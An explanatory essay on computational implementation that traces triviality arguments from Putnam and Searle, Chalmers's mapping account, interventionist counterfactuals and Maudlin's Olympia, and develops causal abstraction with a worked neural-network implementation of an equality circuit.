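# Causal Models and Causal Abstraction as Accounts of Computational Implementation

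## What does it mean for a physical system to implement a computation?

Computational implementation is the relation between a physical system and a computation that the system carries out. A pocket calculator, for example, implements a procedure for adding numbers, and much of cognitive science assumes that brains implement computations too. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1960s about what makes such claims true. One recent answer represents the physical system and the algorithm as two causal models. On this account, the system implements the algorithm only if interventions on one model match interventions on the other under a suitable map. The problems with simpler accounts show most clearly why this one is appealing.

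### Programs and machines

A program is abstract. When Alan Turing defined his machines in 1936, he specified each one by a finite list of instructions for moving along a tape and rewriting the symbols on it. Mathematicians have proved theorems about such lists without specifying what the tape is made of. A laptop, however, is a physical object, and a physicist could describe every voltage in it without mentioning a loop or a variable. Yet the laptop runs some programs and not others, presumably because of something about those voltages. The problem of computational implementation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) calls it, is to say what that something is.

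A program can predict a physical system's behavior without the system implementing that program. Programs predict the flow of rivers, for example, but nobody concludes that a river is running them. The material a system is made of doesn't settle whether it implements a computation either. *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a 1990 address by the philosopher John Searle, collects examples that other writers on computation had readily offered: logic gates worked by cats, mice and cheese, and a flock of pigeons trained to peck as a Turing machine.

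This question matters for systems that nobody programmed, such as brains, though an engineer who wrote the program and built the machine can ignore it. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, David Chalmers (2012) identifies two claims that depend on the answer: that having the right computational structure is enough for having a mind, and that computation provides a general framework for explaining thought and behaviour. Both claims are empty without an account of when a brain has a given computational structure. In *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, Mark Sprevak (2012) adds a worry about circularity. Cognitive science aims to explain minds without presupposing them, but if a brain implements a computation only relative to somebody's beliefs or interests, the explanation already presupposes a mind.

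Artificial neural networks raise the question in a more practical way. They consist of simple numerical units whose connection strengths come from training, and nobody programs the procedure that a trained network follows. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can read every number inside such a network, so in a sense they already know all the low-level causal facts. They still don't know which algorithm, if any, the network carries out.

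### Matching states to states

Hilary Putnam gave one of the earliest and most influential answers in the 1960s. Its general form, called the simple mapping account, has two conditions. First, there must be a map from the physical states of the system to the states of the computation. Second, if the computation goes from state s1 to state s2, then whenever the system is in a physical state that maps to s1, it must next go into one that maps to s2.

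A physical system has far more states than a program does, so the simple mapping account has to let many physical states share a label, just as ordinary electronics treats a range of voltages as a 1. But the account places no limit on which states may share a label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the consequence with a NOT gate, a component that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. If the gate's output is fed back in as its input, it alternates 0, 1, 0, 1. A rock warming one degree at a time in the morning sun goes through the same sequence if its starting temperature is labeled 0, the next degree 1, the next 0 and the next 1. On the simple mapping account, the rock therefore implements the NOT gate's computation.

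Putnam himself came to think that this problem defeats the whole idea. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out his argument, which he published in 1988. An ordinary object such as a rock never returns to exactly the same total physical state, because radiation and gravity from outside keep changing it. We can call its states in the seven successive minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 s1 to s7. To make the rock implement a machine that alternates between two states, A and B, we label s1, s3, s5 and s7 as A and the rest as B, and the rock then goes through ABABABA. The same method works for any machine with finitely many states and no inputs, and for nearly any object. Searle reached a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. He claimed that the wall behind him was implementing the WordStar word processor, because some pattern of molecular movement in it has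 the same structure as the program, and that a big enough wall would implement any program. If that is right, learning that the brain implements some program tells us nothing about the brain. Searle also thought that a tighter definition would not solve the deeper problem, since on his view physics contains no symbols and an observer has to assign them.

Chalmers kept the idea of a map but put much stricter conditions on it. The causal structure of the system must mirror the formal structure of the computation. Putnam's labels cover only one stretch of the rock's history, but a program also determines what would happen from states the machine never enters in a particular run. Chalmers requires the physical system to get those transitions right too, and to do so reliably. The warming rock fails because the sun, rather than the rock's previous temperature, causes each new temperature, and because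 the sequence reverses in the evening. Chalmers also describes a computation as a combinatorial-state automaton, a machine whose overall state is a list of separate components, like the squares of a tape, with a rule for how each component's next value depends on the current ones. Each component must correspond to its own part of the physical system. A computation with 1,000 components of ten possible values each has at least 10^1000 transitions that the system must get right, and there is no reason to expect a wall to do so. Chalmers accepts that plenty of objects will still implement very simple computations, but argues that hardly any will implement a given complicated one.

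This seems to me-free common sense about computers, and most later accounts keep some version of it.

[Correction: the one-sentence paragraph just above is a drafting slip and should be deleted.]

The proposal doesn't define "mirrors" precisely. Chalmers asks for the two structures to be "isomorphic in the obvious way" and suggests that each component of the computation occupy its own physical region, though he allows that there may be alternatives. Trained neural networks are a hard case for that suggestion because they tend to spread a piece of information over many units that carry other information at the same time. Sprevak doubts that the account covers every kind of computation that matters to cognitive science, or that it fully blocks the triviality arguments. Chalmers himself wrote that his definition was not the last word.

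### Causal models

Stating this more exactly requires a more exact way of describing causal structure, which causal models provide. A causal model is a pair $(\mathbf{V}, \mathcal{F})$, where $\mathbf{V}$ is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, and $\mathcal{F}$ contains one function for each variable, called its mechanism. The mechanism determines the variable's value from the values of other variables, called its parents. Y is a parent of X if, for some setting of the other variables, changing Y alone changes the value that X's mechanism returns.

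The running example is a small circuit with seven variables, each either 0 or 1. It comes from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025).

| Variable | Parents | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3, A4 | none | constant 0, unless someone supplies an input |
| B1 | A1, A2 | 1 if A1 equals A2, otherwise 0 |
| B2 | A3, A4 | 1 if A3 equals A4, otherwise 0 |
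| C | B1, B2 | 1 if B1 equals B2, otherwise 0 |

This equality circuit is one possible description of how someone might solve a psychological task that David Premack introduced in 1983. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the relation within one pair, same or different, also holds within the other. The correct answer is yes if the objects match within both pairs, such as two matching diamonds and two matching faces, or within neither. Humans and chimpanzees can do the task, while pigeons have not shown that they can.

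Running a model means starting with the variables that have no parents, then computing each other variable once its parents have values. This gives exactly one result as long as no variable depends on itself through a loop. Suppose the input is 1, 1, 0, 1. A1 and A2 are equal, so B1 is 1. A3 and A4 differ, so B2 is 0. B1 and B2 therefore differ, and C is 0.

An intervention, or more precisely a hard intervention, sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. In the model, it replaces the variable's mechanism with a constant and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Supplying an input is a simple case, since it overrides the constant 0 in the A variables. If we keep the input at 1, 1, 0, 1 and set B1 to 0, C's mechanism now receives two zeros and returns 1.

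| Change to the circuit | A1, A2, A3, A4 | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| set B1 to 0 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| set B2 to 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| set A1 to 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Setting B1 to 0 is different from observing that it is 0. If B1 is 0 in an undisturbed run, we can infer that A1 and A2 differ. That inference fails after the intervention, because A1 and A2 are both still 1. In the last row, A1 changes B1 in the usual way, and C has the same value because A1 affects C only through B1.

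Interventions also reveal structure that can't be seen from the outputs. C is 1 exactly when an even number of the inputs are 1. A device that added all four inputs in a single step and tested whether the sum was even would therefore match the equality circuit on all sixteen inputs. But it would have no intermediate result about the first pair, so an intervention on B1 would have no counterpart in it.

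Many familiar computations fit this format. For a Turing machine, Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest treating the cells of the tape as variables. An intervention then fixes the symbol in a cell so that the machine can't rewrite it. For Chalmers's automata, the variables are the components. In a neural network, each unit can be a variable, and its mechanism is the arithmetic that computes its activity from the units feeding into it.

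### Replacing the word "mirrors"

Once the machine and the algorithm are both causal models, it is a mathematical question whether states and interventions in the machine's detailed model can be translated into the algorithm's simpler one so that intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening. Causal abstraction is the general term for relations of this kind.

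Causal abstraction grew out of causal inference, the study of how to reason about cause and effect, where researchers wanted to know when a coarse description of a complicated system is still causally accurate. Paul Rubenstein and colleagues published a central definition in 2017, and Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern refined the approach in 2019. Others have applied it to weather patterns and human brains. Neural networks suit it unusually well because, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues stress, an experimenter can measure and change every unit exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. *Parasite Features* (2026) treats a network and the algorithm it might implement as two causal models and compares them.

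Geiger, Harding and Icard developed this body of work into an explicit account of implementation, a problem they say the earlier literature had not addressed directly. They present their account as a way of capturing what Chalmers and others meant by mirroring causal structure. Like their account, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) ties implementation to the differences that a system's mechanisms make under intervention. It rejects the view that a system can implement a computation just by passing through a sequence of states that someone can label afterwards.

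Strictly, implementation on this account is a relation between two causal models, both abstract objects, so any precise claim that a brain implements an algorithm first requires a causal model of the brain. The account also depends on which maps between the models one allows. In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that if any map is allowed, almost any neural network implements almost any algorithm.

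## What do interventions add to a counterfactual account?

Suppose someone films a run of the equality circuit on input 1, 1, 0, 1 and builds a panel of seven lamps that replays it. Each time we switch the panel on, its lamps show the right values for all seven variables, but the panel doesn't compare anything. If we forced the A3 lamp on, the B2 lamp would stay off, whereas setting A3 to 1 in the circuit would change B2 to 1.

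This is why Chalmers's condition covers transitions that a particular run never uses, which makes it demanding. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, notes that the requirements branch, because a machine's program also determines what would have followed each state the machine might have entered. Even in the equality circuit, we can leave each of the seven variables alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1. That makes 3^7 = 2,187 combinations, and the circuit has a definite result for each.

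Statements such as "if A3 had been 1, B2 would have been 1" are counterfactuals. Philosophers disagree about what makes them true, and some of their answers don't work well for computation.

### Closest worlds

David Lewis published the best-known analysis of counterfactuals in 1973, and Robert Stalnaker published a similar one in 1968. On Lewis's version, "if P were the case, Q would be the case" is true if Q holds in all the possible worlds closest to ours in which P holds. As Halpern (2011) explains in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, this requires some notion of closeness, on which the formal theory places few conditions. The ordering of worlds must be reflexive and transitive, and each world must be closer to itself than any other world is, but these conditions don't settle which of two non-actual worlds is closer to ours.

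In the earlier run on input 1, 1, 0, 1, B2 was 0 because A3 and A4 differed. To work out what would have happened if B2 had been 1, we could imagine the same input with a broken mechanism at B2, or a different input that makes A3 and A4 match, with every mechanism intact. On a backtracking reading, we imagine the second case, because we reason from B2 being 1 back to the causes that would normally have produced it.

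| | A1, A2, A3, A4 | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| what happened | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "if B2 had been 1", interventionist | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "if B2 had been 1", backtracking | 1, 1, 1, 1 or 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both readings give the same value for C, but they differ if we add a lamp that copies A3. On the backtracking reading, the lamp might have been on if B2 had been 1, although no signal runs from B2 to the lamp. Backtracking can also lose the direction of a computation. Suppose a row of three components copies a value from left to right. On the backtracking reading, the leftmost would have been different if the rightmost had been. The same backtracking counterfactuals are true of a row that copies from right to left.

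Lewis was aware of backtracking, and in 1979 he proposed a way of weighing similarity between worlds that normally rules it out. A long stretch of exactly matching history counts for more than avoiding one small violation of natural law. But these weights are for comparing whole worlds, so someone with a circuit diagram would still have to work out what they imply about B2.

### Setting the variable

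The interventionist reading, which Judea Pearl developed for causal models and James Woodward for causal explanation, treats the supposition as a hard intervention. When we set B2 to 1 and run the circuit forward, A3 and A4 still differ. Geiger and colleagues adopt Woodward's view that to explain something is to find what made a difference to it, and so to be able to say what would have happened if things had been different.

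We can still describe the result in terms of closest worlds if we let the mechanisms determine which worlds are close. Halpern's example is a forest fire after a lightning strike and an arsonist's dropped match. If either was enough to start the fire, the forest still burns in the closest world without the match, but if the fire needed both, it doesn't. The lightning strikes in both cases, so the difference comes from the equation for the fire. Halpern proves that every causal model without feedback corresponds to a closest-worlds structure that makes the same statements true, and that the reverse holds for a subclass of those structures. For a circuit without loops, then, the interventionist reading is compatible with Lewis's framework and adds that the ordering of worlds comes from the circuit's mechanisms.

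Reasoning backwards is still useful for working out what actually happened. In *From Programs to Causal Models*, Icard sets out Pearl's three steps for evaluating a counterfactual: update the model on what we observed, intervene to make the supposition true, then compute the result. Suppose we saw only that B1 was 1 and C was 0. We can infer that B2 was 0, and that A1 and A2 matched while A3 and A4 differed, which leaves four possible inputs. If we then set B2 to 1, C becomes 1 in all four cases, and A3 and A4 still differ.

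Because an intervention sets specific variables to specific values, causal models give no obvious meaning to a counterfactual whose antecedent is a disjunction. For example, "if A3 and A4 had been equal" covers two cases, both being 0 and both being 1. We can evaluate this counterfactual with Lewis's theory, given an ordering of worlds, but in a causal model we first have to choose which of the two values to set.

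### The logic of interventions

In the late 1990s, David Galles and Pearl asked which general laws these counterfactuals obey. They introduced and named the laws of composition, effectiveness and reversibility. Halpern's *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* extended their results to wider classes of models. The main laws are below, with examples from the equality circuit on input 1, 1, 0, 1. One variable affects another if, for some setting of the rest, changing the first changes the second.

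| Law | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | After we set X to x, X is x. | Setting B2 to 1 makes B2 equal 1. |
| Definiteness | After any intervention, each variable has some definite value. | Setting B2 to 1 leaves A3 at 0. |
| Composition | If setting X to x makes W equal w and Y equal y, then also setting W to w leaves Y at y. | Setting A1 to 0 makes B1 equal 0 and C equal 1. Setting both A1 and B1 to 0 still gives C = 1. |
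| Reversibility | If setting X and W makes Y equal y, and setting X and Y makes W equal w, then setting X alone already gives both values. | With A1 at 0, setting B1 to 0 makes C equal 1, and setting C to 1 leaves B1 at 0. Setting A1 alone gives both. |
| Recursiveness | If a chain of effects leads from one variable to another, the second does not affect the first. | A1 affects B1 and B1 affects C, so C does not affect A1. |

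In symbols, with $[X \leftarrow x]\,Y = y$ for "if we set X to x, Y would be y", composition is

$$[X \leftarrow x]\,(W = w) \;\wedge\; [X \leftarrow x]\,(Y = y) \;\Rightarrow\; [X \leftarrow x, W \leftarrow w]\,(Y = y).$$

Definiteness fails on the backtracking reading above. The inputs 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 0, 0 each differ from the actual input in one place. If the two worlds are equally close, it is neither true that A3 would have been 1 nor that it would have been 0. Stalnaker's version avoids this by assuming there is always a single closest world, though this assumption doesn't determine which one.

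Reversibility is less intuitive, and it mostly matters for systems with feedback. If two lamps are each wired to copy the other, turning either one on turns the other on, so reversibility would imply that both were already on. The same argument with "off" would imply that both were already off. The pair violates reversibility because its equations have two solutions, both on and both off, and don't determine which one holds.

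Closest-worlds structures can violate reversibility too, even when every closest world is unique. In Halpern's 2011 counterexample, three variables are all 0 in the actual world. In the next closest world only X1 is 1, in the one after that all three are 1, and all other worlds are further away. If X1 and X2 were 1, X3 would be 1, and if X1 and X3 were 1, X2 would be 1. Yet if X1 were 1, X2 and X3 would both be 0. No causal model without feedback behaves like this, because X2 and X3 would each have to affect the other.

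Halpern proved that effectiveness, definiteness, composition and recursiveness are complete for models without feedback, when combined with ordinary logic and the rule that a variable can't have two values at once. That is, any statement in the basic language of these counterfactuals that holds in all such models follows from these principles. Reversibility doesn't need to be added because Galles and Pearl had shown that it follows from composition and recursiveness. In models with feedback, the correspondence with Lewis's account can fail even if the equations always have exactly one solution. Halpern found a formula that holds in every closest-worlds structure but fails in some of those models.

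### Programs as causal models

We can use these laws to test whether a program counts as a causal model. In 2017 Icard applied the idea of fixing a tape cell to programs in general, where an intervention holds one of the program's stored values fixed for the whole run.

Composition can fail here, even though this sounds like the circuit. In Icard's example, Bea and Cam would each help their neighbour Alf if he were in trouble, unless the other was already helping. In a short program that models this, the first line makes Bea intend to help if Alf is in trouble and Cam isn't helping. The second makes Cam intend to help if Alf is in trouble and Bea isn't helping. The last two lines turn intentions into help. If we set "Alf is in trouble" to 1, both neighbours help. Composition then implies that Cam still helps if we also set "Bea helps" to 1. But Bea is now already helping when the second line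 runs, so Cam never forms the intention and stays at home.

"Bea helps" is 0 when the second line reads it and 1 when the program ends. Holding it at 1 throughout preserves its final value but changes the value the second line reads. Using a separate variable for each moment would restore composition. Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, think it too strict to insist on this, partly because we often can't see a program's internal order. They imagine an image generator that produces clouds and blue sky when asked for a cityscape, but no clouds when asked for a cityscape with a blue sky. They prove that the laws common to all programs are strictly weaker than those of either causal models or closest worlds.

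A year later, in *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*, Ibeling and Icard (2019) described a class of programs that do obey the causal laws. Each program must write each variable at most once and give every variable a value under any computable intervention. Holding a variable at the value it would have had anyway must change nothing. There must also be a computable way of assigning times to the variables so that influence always runs from earlier to later. Programs that meet these conditions make the same counterfactuals true as computable causal models do. A program that computes B1, then B2, then C meets them, but the program about Alf's neighbours does not. *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (2026) studies a related correspondence for logic programs, which state rules instead of steps. There too, interventions have effects only in the causal direction.

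This is good support for the claim that algorithms are causal models, but the same lines of code can pass or fail depending on what we count as a variable. There is also no general method for finding a program's causal structure. Icard proves that no procedure can always decide whether one variable directly influences another. A search through possible interventions will eventually find an influence if there is one, but it may run forever if there isn't.

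### Idle machinery

Counterfactuals concern things that don't happen, which is a problem for anyone who thinks that running the right program is enough for consciousness. Maudlin's argument starts by assuming that a conscious state at a given time depends only on the physical activity at that time. Whether you have a toothache at 12:05, for example, can't depend on an inert object that never interacts with your brain.

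Maudlin describes a clockwork Turing machine called Klara, whose tape is a row of water troughs, each either full or empty. Suppose that running a certain program on a certain tape is enough for a toothache. We rearrange the troughs in the order Klara visits them, and if it visits a trough more than once, we add duplicates connected by pipes. A much simpler device, an arm that travels from left to right, can then make the same changes to the tape by knocking plugs out of some troughs and filling others from a hose. The arm makes the same movements whatever the troughs contain, so Maudlin says it computes at best a constant function.

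Maudlin then adds the missing counterfactuals. He puts a float in each trough and connects it by a chain to its own copy of Klara, which a block of wood holds frozen at the corresponding step. If the water in a trough differs from what the original tape requires, the float moves and the chain pulls out the block. That copy of Klara takes over, and the arm stops. Maudlin calls the assembly Olympia. It responds correctly to every tape, so by his definition it runs the program. On the original tape, however, no float moves and every copy of Klara stands still.

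If running the program is enough to have a toothache, Olympia has one. Disconnecting the copies of Klara doesn't change the physical activity during the run, but it leaves only the arm, which isn't running the program. So either the toothache depends on machinery that does nothing during the run, or running the program isn't enough to have one.

One could reply that if the counterfactuals differ, the activity must differ too. Maudlin answers with the example of a pinball machine. If we remove some pins that the ball never comes near, the ball takes exactly the same path for the same reasons, though a different push would now have a different result. He also imagines hanging a thin piece of metal between the frozen gears of each Klara. If a float ever released the gears, they would jam against the metal. The metal therefore destroys the counterfactuals, so on the view he is attacking, it also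 ends the toothache, but it is hard to see how a piece of metal that touches nothing could do that.

### What the interventionist can answer

None of this is a problem for the interventionist account of implementation itself, because two systems can go through the same activity and have different causal models. Suppose we replace B2's mechanism in the equality circuit with a wire stuck at 0. On input 1, 1, 0, 1, the damaged circuit and the intact one show the same seven values. If we then set A3 to 1, the intact circuit gives B2 = 1 and C = 1, while the damaged one still gives 0 for both. Only the intact circuit implements the equality algorithm with these variables, and the difference between the two is an ordinary physical fact about a wire. Maudlin's piece of metal likewise changes what Olympia would do on other tapes, and therefore what Olympia implements.

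The interventionist could also question whether Olympia runs Klara's program at all. Maudlin varies only the tape, whereas an intervention might put the machine into a different internal state halfway through a run. To do that to Olympia, we would have to stop the arm and release a suitable copy of Klara. Whether this counts as setting one variable depends on which maps we allow between the machine and the program. Even if a strict choice of map excluded Olympia, the underlying puzzle would remain, because the damaged circuit already shows that the same activity can occur with different causal structures.

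Bishop (2002) challenges the same point in *Counterfactuals cannot count*. He accepts a weaker conclusion than Putnam's, that over a finite period every open system implements the trace (the sequence of states in a single run) of an automaton running a given program on a given input. Bishop concludes that a functional account can never explain feelings or visual experiences. An interventionist can agree about traces and deny that a trace is an implementation, for the same reason that the lamp panel isn't an equality circuit. But this reply doesn't show that the extra structure matters to experience, which is what Bishop disputes.

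*Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem* (Klein, 2008) tries to save the link between computation and consciousness by changing the account of implementation. The problem, as Klein describes it, is that consciousness depends on activity while computation depends on structure. His solution uses dispositions, tendencies that a thing can have without showing them, as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. On his theory, computational activity depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the implementing material, so extra machinery is unnecessary. A system can then implement a program running on some inputs but not on others. Presumably the metal between Klara's gears would limit which tapes Olympia could handle but would not affect a run that never uses those gears.

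This is a promising way to deal with the idle copies, but it weakens the counterfactual requirement that ruled out the lamp panel. If a system can run a program on only some inputs, Klein must use the requirement about intrinsic changes to explain why one input isn't enough, or why Maudlin's arm doesn't qualify on its single tape. Klein (2019) connects Maudlin's case to "exploding implementation" arguments, which resemble Putnam's argument about the rock. *Conscious Computations*, a direct reply to Maudlin, instead argues that he confuses an algorithm for computing a function with the actual computations. That distinction helps only if we can identify the actual computation without relying on the idle machinery again.

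Chalmers wanted an account of implementation to support two claims. The first is that computation explains behaviour. Supporting it requires facts about what a system would do across many inputs, and interventions supply them. Maudlin allows that intelligence and understanding look more like dispositions than a toothache does, though he thinks his argument still has some force against computational accounts of them. The second claim is that the right computation is enough for a mind, and interventions alone don't support it, at least where consciousness is concerned. Its defenders have to reject Maudlin's assumption about activity or find a theory like Klein's that respects it. If they reject the assumption, they have to accept a strange possibility that Maudlin describes, in which two recordings of a brain match neuron for neuron but the person was conscious only during the first, because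 someone cut a connection before the second that neither episode used.

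## When is an algorithm a causal abstraction of a system?

A machine and the algorithm it runs rarely have the same variables. A processor has billions of voltages, while the equality circuit has seven variables with two values each. To compare interventions on the two, we need to translate between their variables, and a bad translation can lose the causal facts we wanted to compare.

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with cholesterol. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but some experiments found that raising it increased the disease and others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. According to the consensus the paper cites, LDL is harmful and HDL is protective, so two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects.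 A model with only two variables, total cholesterol and heart disease, can't correctly predict the effects of both diets.

### Intervening and translating

An exact transformation is a pair of maps that avoids this problem. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the low-level model, which describes the machine, and $\mathcal{H}$ the high-level model, which describes the algorithm. The first map, $\tau$, takes states of $\mathcal{L}$ to states of $\mathcal{H}$, where a state is a full list of values for all the variables. The second map, $\omega$, takes interventions on $\mathcal{L}$ to interventions on $\mathcal{H}$. If $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the low-level model after intervention $i$, and Run gives the state that a model ends up in, the maps must satisfy

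$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every low-level intervention $i$ that $\omega$ translates. On the left, we intervene on the machine, let it run, and translate the final state into the algorithm's variables. On the right, we translate the intervention first, then carry it out on the algorithm and run that instead. Both routes must lead to the same state. Doing nothing counts as an empty intervention, so the equation covers ordinary runs too.

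In the cholesterol example, $\tau$ adds LDL and HDL and leaves heart disease unchanged. The two diets are different low-level interventions, but $\omega$ has to map both to the same setting of total cholesterol, so the right side of the equation is the same for both diets while the left side differs.

Both maps must be surjective, which means everything at the high level has at least one counterpart at the low level. For $\omega$, this means every intervention on the algorithm corresponds to at least one intervention on the machine. The map $\omega$ must also preserve order: if one low-level intervention consists of another plus some further settings, the same must hold for their translations. Rubenstein and colleagues give an example where this fails. Suppose X1 is always 1, X2 varies, and the high-level variable is their sum. Setting X2 to 0 makes the sum 1, and then setting X1 to 0 as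 well makes the sum 0. The second low-level step adds to the first, but the high-level translations set the same variable to different values, so one can't be an extension of the other.

The original definition covers models with random variation, where the two routes must lead to the same probability distribution. The equation above is the deterministic version that Geiger and colleagues use. Rubenstein and colleagues also prove that exact transformations can be chained, so if a program is an exact transformation of some assembly code, and the assembly code is an exact transformation of the hardware, then the program is an exact transformation of the hardware.

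### Stricter definitions

Exact transformation is still a weak requirement because it compares the models only under a chosen set of interventions. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) found pairs of models that meet this requirement even though neither seems to be an abstraction of the other.

Their simplest example works for any two models. We allow only the empty intervention, which changes nothing, and in each model we give all the probability to a single background condition. We then let $\tau$ map every state of the first model to the one state that occurs in the second. The equation holds, and it also holds in the other direction. This is close to Putnam's argument about the rock, since it matches only one actual history. Beckers and Halpern exclude such cases by requiring a uniform transformation, which must give a match for every probability distribution over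 the low-level background conditions.

Requiring a uniform transformation isn't enough either. Suppose X2 copies X1 in one model, and the two variables are independent in another. The only interventions we allow are setting X1 in the first model and setting both variables to the same value in the second. Either way, both variables end up with the value we chose. Each model is therefore a uniform transformation of the other, with a $\tau$ that leaves every state unchanged, even though only one of them contains a causal link. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) describes similar problems with exact transformations. One of its examples stays exact after the high-level model loses a causal link, and others stay exact after we swap the translations of equally probable values.

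The copying example goes wrong because we chose $\omega$ separately from $\tau$. If $\tau$ matches X1 in one model with X1 in the other, setting X1 should not translate into setting both variables. Beckers and Halpern therefore let $\tau$ determine $\omega$. Setting X1 to 1 leaves possible all the states in which X1 is 1, and no others. If $\tau$ maps these exactly onto the states that some high-level intervention leaves possible, the two interventions correspond. Otherwise, the low-level intervention has no counterpart.

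They also require every high-level state to come from at least one low-level state. This rules out a high-level model with an extra switch that is on in every translated state but would make all the other variables behave arbitrarily if it were off. A high-level model that meets these conditions is a $\tau$-abstraction of the low-level model.

A strong abstraction must also have a low-level counterpart for every high-level intervention, which excludes some useful models. Suppose the low-level variables are the pixels of a 100 by 100 grid, and the high-level variables are the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The two halves share a quarter of the grid, so the numbers can't differ by more than 2,500, and setting one limits the values the other can take. A different problem arises when the high-level variables are the kinetic and potential energy of a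 falling object. Setting the object's mass affects both energies but doesn't correspond to setting either to a particular value. Beckers and Halpern keep the weaker definition for such cases. The stronger definition seems right for algorithms, because the equality circuit has a definite result for every combination of settings of B1 and B2.

### A group of variables for each step

The strictest definition in the series is constructive abstraction. We divide the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups, with one group $\Pi_X$ for each high-level variable $X$ and possibly a leftover group that we ignore. For each $X$, a map $\pi_X$ turns the values of the variables in $\Pi_X$ into a value of $X$. The function $\tau$ applies all these maps to a low-level state, and $\omega$ applies the corresponding maps to an intervention that sets one or more whole groups. The high-level model is a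 constructive abstraction of the low-level one if $\tau$ and $\omega$ form an exact transformation.

Averages are a simple example. Suppose n causes affect m effects linearly, and we replace the causes by their average and the effects by theirs. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that this is an exact transformation if every cause has the same total influence, a, on the effects, and if we only set all the causes or all the effects together. The average effect is then a·n/m times the average cause, plus noise. If the influences differed, raising the average through one cause would do more than raising it through another, as happened with LDL and HDL.

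Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstraction to be the most common kind in practice. It is also the closest to Chalmers's requirement that each component of a computation have its own part of the physical system. The groups of low-level variables must be separate, but they don't need to be physically compact.

### A network that implements the equality circuit

Geiger and colleagues give a small neural network that has the equality circuit as a constructive abstraction. It has four inputs X1 to X4, a first layer of units H1 to H4, a second layer K1 to K4, and an output Y. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's values by a matrix of weights, and then a function called ReLU replaces any negative result with 0. Written out for each unit, the calculations are:

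$$\begin{aligned} H_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(X_1 - X_2), & H_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(X_2 - X_1), \\ H_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(X_3 - X_4), & H_4 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(X_4 - X_3), \end{aligned}$$

$$\begin{aligned} K_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(H_1 + H_2 - H_3 - H_4), & K_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(H_1 + H_2), \\ K_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(H_3 + H_4 - H_1 - H_2), & K_4 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(H_3 + H_4), \end{aligned}$$

$$Y = \mathrm{ReLU}(K_1 + K_2 - 0.99\,K_3 - 0.99\,K_4).$$

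At most one of H1 and H2 is above 0, and together they add up to the size of the difference between X1 and X2. H3 and H4 do the same for X3 and X4. K1 and K2 compare the two differences, while K3 and K4 pass them on. The whole network therefore computes

$$Y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\,\big||X_1 - X_2| - |X_3 - X_4|\big| - 0.99\,|X_1 - X_2| - 0.99\,|X_3 - X_4|\,\big).$$

The paper prints the two weights of 0.99 without their minus signs. With positive signs, Y would be 1.98 whenever both pairs differ, and the network would give the wrong answer on four of the sixteen inputs. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues include the minus signs in their formula for a larger version of the network.

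The groups and maps are as follows. The second layer is the leftover group.

| Circuit variable | Group in the network | Map |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3, A4 | X1, X2, X3, X4, one each | same value |
| B1 | H1 and H2 | 1 if H1 equals H2, otherwise 0 |
| B2 | H3 and H4 | 1 if H3 equals H4, otherwise 0 |
| C | Y | 1 if Y is 0 or less, otherwise 0 |

We can test this with an interchange intervention, which changes a run on one input by setting a variable to the value it takes on another input. The first two rows below are ordinary runs. In the third, the network runs on the first input, but we set H1 and H2 to the values they take on the second input.

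| Run | X1–X4 | H1–H4 | K1–K4 | Y | Translated B1, B2, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first input | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1, 0, 0 |
| second input | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0, 1, 0 |
| first input, with H1 and H2 from the second | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

In the third run, K3 and K4 contribute −1.98 to the output, which ReLU turns into 0, and this translates to C = 1. The equality circuit gives the same state. B1 is 0 on the second input, so we set B1 to 0 on the first input, which gives B2 = 0 and C = 1.

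The match also holds for other choices of inputs. On inputs of 0s and 1s, H1 and H2 can only be (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the same is true of H3 and H4. The later layers depend only on the sum of each pair, which is 0 if the two inputs are equal and 1 if they differ. Y is 0.01 if exactly one sum is 1, and 0 otherwise. So the network agrees with the circuit however we combine these values.

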